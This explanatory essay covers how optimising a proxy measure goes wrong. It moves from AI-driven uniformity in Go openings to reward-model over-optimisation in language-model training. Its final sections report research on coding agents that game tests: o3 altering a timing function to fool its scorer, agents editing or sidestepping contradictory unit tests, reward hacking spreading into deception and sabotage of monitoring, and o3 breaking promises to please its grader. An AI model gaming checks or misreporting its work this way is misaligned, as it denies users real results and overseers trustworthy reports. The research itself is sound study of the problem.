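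The five most popular patterns of the earlier period quickly fell out of use. The most popular pattern of the later period had almost never appeared before, but its share rose to 18.7%. For years, the top four patterns had together made up 8–13% of those played, but after 2017 this figure rose to as much as 37%.

The researchers also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. If *s*ᵢ is the share of pattern *i*, the index is the sum of the squared shares:

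*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

If players use four patterns equally often, *H* is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If one pattern has a share of 70% and the other three have 10% each, *H* is 0.52. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular patterns that would produce the same concentration. The index for professional Go rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to a drop from 200 equally popular patterns to 20. A pattern with a share of 18.7% adds 0.035 to the index, so a single sequence probably accounts for most of the increase.

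Before 2017, the top and bottom tenths of professionals, by world ranking, relied on popular patterns to a similar degree. Both groups then converged on fewer patterns, but the top players did so more. In 2021 the ten most popular patterns made up 66.8% of those the top group played and 52.6% of those the bottom group played. Choi and colleagues suggest that it takes great skill to understand a pattern that comes without an explanation, and to follow it up well. Top players also had no stronger human to learn from. But the figures do not rule out that top players simply studied the programs more.

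The study has no comparison group of professionals who played without programs, so other changes in Go around 2017 could have contributed. The programs are still by far the most likely cause, because the change came suddenly after more than a decade of stability, and players converged on patterns that the programs rate highly. The size of their effect is less certain, since nobody knows how openings would have developed without them.

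### Better and more novel moves

Players may have converged on a few patterns because those patterns are better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked at the quality of professionals' play by analysing 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. They considered only the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, KataGo chose its own best move, and the researchers compared the two moves' chances of winning:

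quality = 100% − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's gives 50%, the player's move scores 98%. The average score changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17.

Novelty also jumped after the programs arrived. To measure it, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from their records of earlier games, and subtracted that move's number from 60. If the first nine moves match an earlier game and the tenth does not, the game's novelty is 50. This measure normally tends to fall over time, because the more games are on record, the longer a new game takes to differ from all of them.

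Before then, novel moves scored about 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09 points. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement in quality.

Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move would add up to roughly 18 percentage points against an opponent who had not improved. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (TuesdayBornWhale, 2025), a post by a competitive Go player who trains with programs, argues instead that these data suggest a minimal effect on human performance, and the improvement per move does look small.

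Another weakness of the measure is that a player who copies KataGo gets a high score even when KataGo is wrong. Morse says Shin Jin-seo sometimes points out such errors in his commentaries. KataGo is still a much better judge than any person, so copying its errors probably explains only a small part of the gain.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had merely memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of the moves in their data matched KataGo's choice, and when they removed these, the quality of the rest still rose. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99% of games had left all recorded sequences by move 21. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's best line. Human novelty still increased when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, as if people could have seen them before 2016. Players may also have copied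 moves that KataGo ranks second or that another program prefers, but it would be hard to explain all these results by memory alone.

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes an earlier study in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Army life may have held the soldiers back in other ways, but the result supports the view that the programs made players better. It does not show whether the programs also made players more alike.

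### How openings became both newer and more alike

Novelty measures how much a game differs from past games, while concentration measures how similar games played in the same year are to each other. Both increase if everyone abandons an old pattern for the same new one.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because Shin and colleagues counted a sequence as new only the first time it was played. But they looked at the whole board, where players can combine the same few corner patterns in many ways, while Choi and colleagues looked at one corner. With 20 patterns available in each of four corners, there are 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations, more than twice the number of games in Choi and colleagues' data, even before counting the order in which players start and interrupt the patterns. Morse thinks the main thing the programs taught people is this flexibility. A player can leave any pattern unfinished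 if a move elsewhere is worth more, and strong players now rely more on such principles than on long memorised sequences.

Beheim analysed 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024, mainly by their first two moves. The diversity of these openings was lowest in 2012, before any program could beat a top professional, and rose moderately when such programs arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its earlier level.

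| Study | What the researchers compared | Change after the programs arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Eight-move patterns in one corner | Players converged on far fewer patterns |
| Shin and colleagues | Sequences of moves on the whole board | Games left all earlier sequences sooner |
| Beheim | The first two moves | Diversity rose moderately, with a brief burst of change |

Beheim concludes that the programs' influence on openings was fairly small by historical standards. Players experimented much more in the early twentieth century, and many of their ideas died out after the Second World War. He also finds that diversity fell as players formed a few large communities instead of many small ones, so some of the uniformity that people blame on programs predates them. His results do not contradict those of Choi and colleagues, because they cover only two moves, too few to reveal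 a change in how players continue in the corner.

Choi and colleagues found that professionals also now spend less of their time during a game on the standard patterns, which they have prepared in advance, and more on the later stages, where preparation no longer helps. Michelle Kim reports that the middle of the game has become the crucial part. There are too many possible positions there to memorise, so players have to rely on their own judgement.

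### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul, with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Morse estimates that the handicap was worth about 18.5 points at the start. According to the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (2026), he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and was not allowed to calculate during his turns.

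He lost the first game. He told reporters afterwards that KataGo's third move was so unexpected that he wanted to ask for a restart, and Yangcheng Evening News quotes him as saying that the move had ruined all his preparation. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

In the second game, Shin Jin-seo chose a famous, very long corner sequence that filled much of the space where KataGo could have caught up. Morse says he played it perfectly because he had memorised KataGo's answers. In the third, by Morse's account, he deliberately gave up some of his lead to simplify the position. AlphaGo's slack moves sometimes had the same effect, but Shin knew how many points he was giving up and why.

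Shin Jin-seo had a large handicap and favourable conditions, and KataGo played without its special settings for handicap games, so the result does not mean that people have caught up. But Morse says that FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals with the same handicap, and usually loses the others by a tiny margin. By that standard, a margin of 11.5 points is remarkable, though one match cannot show how much training with programs helped Shin Jin-seo.

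### Art, strength and access

Lee Sedol retired three years after losing to AlphaGo. He told Michelle Kim that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves from an answer key is not art. He used to inspire fans by developing new techniques, and he said his reason for playing had vanished. The Chinese champion Ke Jie said in 2021 that it was tiring and painful to watch the same openings again and again.

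Lee accepts that players have improved. Jang (2026) reports in the Korean newspaper Financial News that in September 2026 he described the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo as the difference between heaven and earth. He said Go had shown that people's abilities rise quickly as they learn from AI. He also told Michelle Kim that AI might help someone play a masterpiece, a nearly perfect game between two equal players. His complaint is about what players do to become strong, so measuring the quality of their moves cannot settle it.

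Shin Jin-seo still finds meaning in the game. He told Michelle Kim that his games can tell stories in a way no program's could, and that the program gives him a reason to keep improving. Fans also seem to find human games special. The South Korean commentator Park Jeong-sang says that games between programs are too complex to follow and too flawless to be exciting. People enjoy watching players make mistakes and recover from them.

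The programs have also given more people access to strong training. Nam says that players used to learn by studying under top male professionals and competing in male circles that women found difficult to enter. Now women can train with the same programs as everyone else. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, which she lost to Shin Jin-seo. Two years later Kim Chae-young won the postseason playoffs of the Korean Go League, where she was the only woman. She says that analysing men's games with a program showed her that the men were not invincible. These are individual successes, and nobody has measured how much the programs contributed to them, but Nam's account of how access improved is convincing.

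Michelle Kim also reports that programs have narrowed the gap between players by helping everyone perfect their openings. Choi and colleagues found that the best players adopted the new patterns most. Both could be true, because Choi and colleagues measured which patterns players used, not how much stronger the players became.

Training with a program can also displace the company of other players. In a discussion of *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that programs are poor partners for playing and reviewing games because they cannot talk about the games, and that their great strength makes this worse. Players at the commenter's school turned to the programs anyway, though these could not replace the social and cultural exchange between people, which a winning probability does not measure.

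### Why professionals adopted the programs' measure

AlphaGo's objective covers the result of a game, and KataGo's also covers the score. Neither program was built to change how people play, and neither objective accounts for the variety of human openings or the pleasure of inventing one. Beheim points out that the programs' advice ignores people's preferences for elegance and excitement.

Competition pushed professionals to give up older patterns. If a professional is fond of an old corner pattern that lowers the chance of winning by two percentage points, dropping it gains those two points whether or not the opponent has dropped such patterns too. Every professional therefore has a reason to switch, even if all of them would enjoy the game more with varied openings. Once most have switched, a player who holds out starts at a disadvantage. People with less at stake face less pressure, and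 Morse tells weaker players that they can ignore the programs and still have a good time.

This differs from value capture, because professionals already wanted to win, and a program's estimate is a better guide to winning than the rules of thumb it replaced. For Lee, trying to win had also been a way to create something new. When it no longer was, he stopped competing rather than adopt the programs' measure as his idea of what Go was for.

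## A language model trained to please a learned judge

Unlike the winner of a game of Go, the quality of an answer to a question is not determined by rules. People can usually say which of two answers they prefer, but they cannot rate every answer a language model produces during training. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's choices, and use its scores as the reward.

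### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers that models had written to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a less preferred one. OpenAI collected rankings for 33,000 prompts.

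A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced, so that it outputs a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*), for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. The standard method assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

*P*(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimise the average of −ln *P* over all the choices people made. A choice the model gave a 73% chance adds 0.31 to this loss, and one it gave a 27% chance adds 1.31, so training mainly corrects the confident mistakes. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, adding the same constant to every score does not change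 these chances, so only the differences between scores matter.

The resulting judge differs from what people want in several ways. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. They had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what users wanted. OpenAI also told them to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

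### Selecting answers and training on them

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-*n* selection. The language model writes *n* answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change. Reinforcement learning instead trains the language model, using the score as the reward for each answer it writes.

Researchers measure how far either method moves a system from the original model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *π*₀(*y*) is the original model's probability of giving answer *y*, and *π*(*y*) is the probability after optimisation, then:

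KL = Σ *π*(*y*) ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*))

If the original model gives a particular answer one time in a hundred, a system that always gives that answer has a KL divergence from the original of ln 100, or about 4.6. A reward model learns from answers similar to the original model's, and its scores may be unreliable for very different ones. OpenAI therefore reduced InstructGPT's reward in proportion to the KL divergence.

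### A large model in place of people

Researchers would need people to judge huge numbers of answers to find out how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before its answers get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

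As optimisation continued, the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. The researchers defined a distance *d* as the square root of the KL divergence and found formulas that fit the gold score well:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

*R* is the improvement over the original model. Roughly, *α* measures how quickly the score rises at first and *β* how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. Both depend on the method and on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then confirmed it in an experiment with values up to 60,000.

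For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the curve is easy to calculate. The table uses the illustrative values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.3.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | KL divergence | Distance (*d*) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

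The peak comes at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), which here corresponds to about 43 answers. Most of the benefit comes from the first few answers. Choosing from 1,000 answers takes more than 20 times as much computation as choosing from 43 and gives a worse result than choosing from 16.

Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

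They attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. In other experiments, for example, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Independent, normally distributed noise, like the luck in the pupils' test scores, cannot explain the decline, because it would only make the gold score rise less than expected.

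The experiment's main weakness is that its gold standard is itself a model. The curves show how far a small model departs from a larger one of similar design, not how far either departs from people's judgements. The experiment also leaves out the mistakes that a real reward model inherits from the people who label its data. Its formulas are good evidence that over-optimisation follows a regular pattern, but developers cannot use them to locate the peak for human judgements.

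### Why the true reward turns downwards

The theorem about neglected features describes where optimisation ends up. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains why the true reward can rise and then fall along the way.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions given less weight. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. A policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are the frequencies, and a reward function gives the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides, because the frequencies cannot be negative and must fit the way the environment works.

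The following two-dimensional example uses invented numbers. Suppose the proxy is *x* and the true reward is *x* + *y*. Neither *x* nor *y* can be negative, and 2*x* + *y* cannot exceed 6. Training starts at (0, 2) and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Point | Proxy (*x*) | True reward (*x* + *y*) |
|---|---|---|
| Start (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Training reaches the edge (2, 2) | 2 | 4 |
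| Highest proxy (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |

At first, training moves straight along the *x* axis, and both rewards rise. At (2, 2) it reaches the edge of the region and can raise *x* further only by sliding along the edge, which lowers *y* twice as fast. The proxy still rises, but the true reward falls. In a real problem, training may reach many such edges, and each one changes its direction. The risk of a harmful turn increases as training continues, but it is smaller if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small.

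Karwowski and colleagues prove that developers who know the angle is at most *θ* should stop training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin *θ* times its steepest possible gain. In the example the angle is 45°, so the threshold is 0.71. The gain is 1 until training reaches the edge and 0.45 along it, so training stops at (2, 2), just before the true reward begins to fall.

The rule is cautious because it allows for every true reward within the angle. If people really valued *x* − *y*, which is also 45° from the proxy, sliding along the edge would raise the true reward from 0 to 3, and stopping at the edge would forgo that gain.

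The researchers tested these ideas in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, with randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Early stopping prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The 19.3% depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate for language models. The stopping rule would be hard to apply to language models, because developers would need a reliable limit on the angle, and the rule may not prevent the fall if they set that limit too low.

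### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty also relies on the assumption that a model close to the original is safe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this assumption can fail when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. The KL divergence is an average, so a very rare change in behaviour adds little to it, however much reward the change brings.

The result depends on whether the distribution of rewards is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a reward above *t* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the original model's answers score above *t* with probability 1/*t*³, and the very high scores are all errors. After training, the model gives its usual answers 99% of the time and answers that score above 1,000 the other 1%. The original model gives such an answer once in a billion times. The average reward rises by more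 than 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15.

The model can lower the KL divergence by exploiting larger errors less often. If one in 10,000 of its answers scores above 100,000, the average reward again rises by more than 10, but the KL divergence falls to about 0.0024. No penalty on the KL divergence can prevent this, because the model can always find a larger and rarer error. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so people gain nothing. If the scores were not heavy-tailed, and the chance of a score above *t* were *e*^(−*t*), either change would have a KL divergence of about 10.

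"Catastrophic" here means all the benefit of optimisation disappears, not that the model becomes worse than the original. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing with an ordinary penalty. They consider failure more likely if developers cap the KL divergence at a fixed value.

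Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring random text and answers from a language model, and by searching for text with unusually high scores. Nearly all the evidence pointed to light tails. A model that responded 1% of the time with the highest-scoring text they found would have a KL divergence of about 13, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They could not search all possible texts, so rare, enormous errors may still exist.

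The researchers prove that relaxing the penalty can raise true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. The most likely explanation is that a reward model's errors depend on how good the answer is. For example, a reward model might score excellent and terrible answers perfectly but make large random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors would average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores would go to mediocre answers. Alternatively, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the two open ones.

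### Later measurements

Developers now use automatic checks for many tasks with a definite answer, but many training recipes still include reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of DeepSeek R1, whose final training stage combines automatically checked reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. They model the quality of answers as normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, and prove that the average improvement in quality cannot exceed

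*σ*√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

*K* is the limit on the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Comparisons give information only about the answers compared, and *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers. At best, a system can pick the best relevant answer among these, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws.

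The two limits should therefore grow together. Setting the KL limit too low wastes information, and setting it too high risks over-optimisation. Doubling the KL limit requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, more than ten times the size of Gao and colleagues'. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score for each proxy grew in line with √(ln *M*), as they predicted. For the smallest proxies, however, ln *M* fitted almost equally well, so the steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. The gold standard was again a model, and the experiment did not include reinforcement learning.

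In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models, with a general-purpose language model as the judge. The judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, a common method for tasks such as medical advice. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one from another company scored the trained model's answers to new questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

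A judge that is always too generous by the same amount could not produce this pattern, because its score would rise and fall with the stronger judge's. The stronger judge may also have made errors that changed during training. But the trained model's answers had become more uniform and formulaic, which supports the view that the model had learned to satisfy the criteria superficially. When the researchers left out a random half of the criteria at each step, the score on science questions fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5.

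The same problem occurs in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Developers can collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model as the language model changes. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

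These experiments measure average scores, which don't show what a model has learned. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model apologised persistently, and its training collapsed.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select answers. In that analysis, the true reward may rise and then fall, but it may also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

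### Legal models that stopped answering

A decline can begin almost immediately if the reward has little to do with the task. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions. They scored its answers with a formula rather than a learned reward model. The formula rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, but gave no credit for correct answers. They chose this reward to see what would happen to a model trained to sound like a lawyer.

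They tested the model on 320 questions from 16 tasks:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model had mostly stopped answering yes or no. Its accuracy when it did answer seems to have improved, but that estimate comes from only about 35 answers and has a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 79%. On a separate set of 84 questions, the trained model answered only five and got one right. The study therefore shows that the model answered far less often after training, but not whether its legal ability changed.

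The reward for length probably caused much of this. The model was instructed to put its answer at the end of each response, which could contain at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The formula rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, more than would fit. Responses grew until they reached the limit, often leaving no room for an answer.

Sahoo and Shenk argue that not answering is the optimal response to any reward that judges only style and does not penalise a missing answer. Their proof supports only the weaker claim that such a reward gives the model no reason either to answer or to avoid answering. If adding "Answer: Yes" to a long response doesn't change its style, the response scores the same with or without it. Only the length limit gave the model a reason not to answer, because the answer took up tokens that could have earned more reward.

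Accuracy on the set of 84 questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476, with no sign of an early improvement. The study covers one model, one training run and one set of weights in the formula. Mixed rewards can fail too. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that earned separate points for searching, for citations that looked well supported and for the right format. Its reward held at about 0.50 while its rate of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum length did not help, so the structure of the reward caused the decline there.

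Sahoo and Shenk have not yet run the equivalent test on their legal model. Giving the model more space would show whether it failed to answer because it ran out of space or because it had learned to avoid committing itself.

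## Coding agents that pass the test and miss the task

The formula that rewarded the legal model ignored whether its answers were right. In programming, developers can check whether an answer is right by running the code. They often use unit tests, which are short pieces of code that run part of a program on a chosen input and check the output. A test is quick, needs no human judge and, unlike a reward model, gives no extra credit for a long or confident answer. Programmers already had large collections of tests for checking their own work.

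Tests now supply much of the reward for coding agents, which are language models that can read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traces this kind of training to OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Developers have since extended it to many other tasks. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on the environments in which models practise. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench, in which models try to fix problems in real software, also use tests to determine success, so training and evaluation can have the same blind spots.

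A test result is objective, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that such checks are narrow because they cover only the outcome, not how the model reached it. According to the US standards agency NIST, developers started to encounter reward hacking in language models as they began using reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development.

### A formula that fits three tests

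Suppose the task is to write a function that squares a whole number. The tests check that it turns 2 into 4, 3 into 9 and 5 into 25. This function passes all of them:

*f*(*n*) = *n*² + (*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 5)

The product is zero only when *n* is 2, 3 or 5, so the function is wrong for every other input. It returns 14 for 4 and 380 for 10. A coding agent would more likely write the three expected answers into the program, but the formula shows why adding tests does not solve the problem. If the developers add a test for 7, the agent can pass it by multiplying the product by (*n* − 7). A test the agent cannot see works better. One hidden test on a random number from 1 to 100 would expose the original formula 97 times out of 100.

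Training can make such hacks more common. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts at some hard problems are hacks, which always pass, and 10% of its honest attempts succeed. In each round, the developers keep the attempts that pass and train the model until its new attempts contain the same mix of hacks and honest work as the ones they kept.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that are hacks | Attempts that pass | Attempts that really solve the problem |
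|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 34.5% | 41.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 85.6% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 98.1% | 98.3% | 0.2% |

The pass rate looks like rapid progress, while real solutions nearly disappear. The example is exaggerated, because the model's ability to solve tasks properly would normally improve during training too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview published by MIRI, cites some evidence from Alibaba's Qwen team that successful cheating reinforces itself in practice.

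### Asking a model not to cheat

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published an account of reward hacking in leading models. Some of the hacks were elaborate. OpenAI's o3, for example, altered the function that reports the time, in order to trick the program that scored its work. METR also tried different instructions, and Rogero reproduces the results:

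| What METR added to the prompt | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to keep to the methods the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A request to avoid shortcuts because the work would help Alzheimer's researchers | 70% |

These rates are weak evidence of how often models hack in ordinary use. But they are evidence against the explanation that the models hacked only because nobody had told them shortcuts were unwelcome. If that were so, asking them to use the intended methods should have helped.

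### Tests that contradict the task

It is often hard to tell whether an agent that passes a test has cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that can't be passed honestly. Its tasks come from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of smaller programming problems, and a language model altered their tests to conflict with the written task description. In some versions, one test requires a wrong answer, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In others, a new test contradicts an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that the original correct solution failed the altered tests.

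Agents had instructions to follow the description over the tests, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain the problem if the two conflicted. Any agent that passed had broken these instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the tasks with contradictory tests, o3 passed 49% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the simpler problems with one wrong test.

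Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, some of which obeyed the ban on editing them. One method returned an object that counts as equal to anything, instead of an ordinary number. Another counted how often the tests had called a function and changed its answer accordingly, which lets a program pass two contradictory tests.

More capable models generally had higher cheating rates, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Part of this pattern may arise because the benchmark counts only successful cheating, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails appears not to cheat.

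Critics of the chess study objected that the models could not win by playing properly. These agents could not pass the tests without cheating either, but they had clear instructions to stop if the tests were wrong. Even so, the set-up sent a mixed message, because it reported each failure and required another attempt, up to ten in all. When agents could end the task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Most of the cheating by these two OpenAI models thus depended on having no accepted way to give up. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

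Prompt wording also mattered. On the simpler problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strict one. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. METR's requests had much less effect, perhaps because they only ruled out bad methods, while the strict prompt also described what to do when no good method existed.

Developers can also restrict access to the tests. Hiding them nearly eliminated successful cheating, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access restored that performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but it didn't prevent the other kinds of cheating.

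Another limitation of hidden tests is that an honest attempt with a bug also fails them. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld compared hidden tests with two other ways of detecting reward hacking, checking for edits to the test files and asking a language model to judge the work. They saw explicit reward hacking by two commercial agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. Judges do less well on complicated work. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, they caught 86–89% of the cheating on simpler problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench.

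### When cheating spreads

An agent that learns to cheat on tests may also learn to misbehave in other ways. According to Rogero's description, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) found that a model which learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

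Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model could still hack and earn reward for it, but this led to much less of the other misconduct. Rogero's explanation is that a model with permission to hack is still following instructions, so training no longer reinforces disobedience.

If that is right, a model can learn different things from the same action with the same reward, depending on what it has been told people want. That would be hard to explain if the model had learned only isolated tricks. But Rogero adds that researchers poorly understand why the technique works, and that later work has found gaps in it. The technique also does not make the tests a better measure of the task.

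### A habit, a picture of the grader or a goal

A coding agent might, for example, mark difficult tests so that the computer skips them. It may do this simply because similar code earned reward in the past. It may also have an internal representation of its grader, the process that scores its work. Or it may choose its actions because it expects the grader to approve. Behaviour alone rarely shows which explanation is right, since all three can produce the same code.

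In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. They tested for this by changing those beliefs and checking whether the behaviour changed too.

They did this by training models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. In one experiment, the documents given to one copy of a model described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. A second copy read the reverse. The documents never showed an AI system acting on these preferences, so the models had no example to imitate. If *R* is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is:

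gap = *R*(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − *R*(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

A model that codes only from habit, or one that represents its grader but doesn't act on that representation, should write the same code in both cases, so the gap should be about zero. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The documents have to give the two parties opposing preferences because, in early trials that gave only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it.

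Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They used three matters of coding style and 14 evaluations. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. This growth was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little.

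Style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty as the subject. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing and leadership wanted honesty | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished |
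|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

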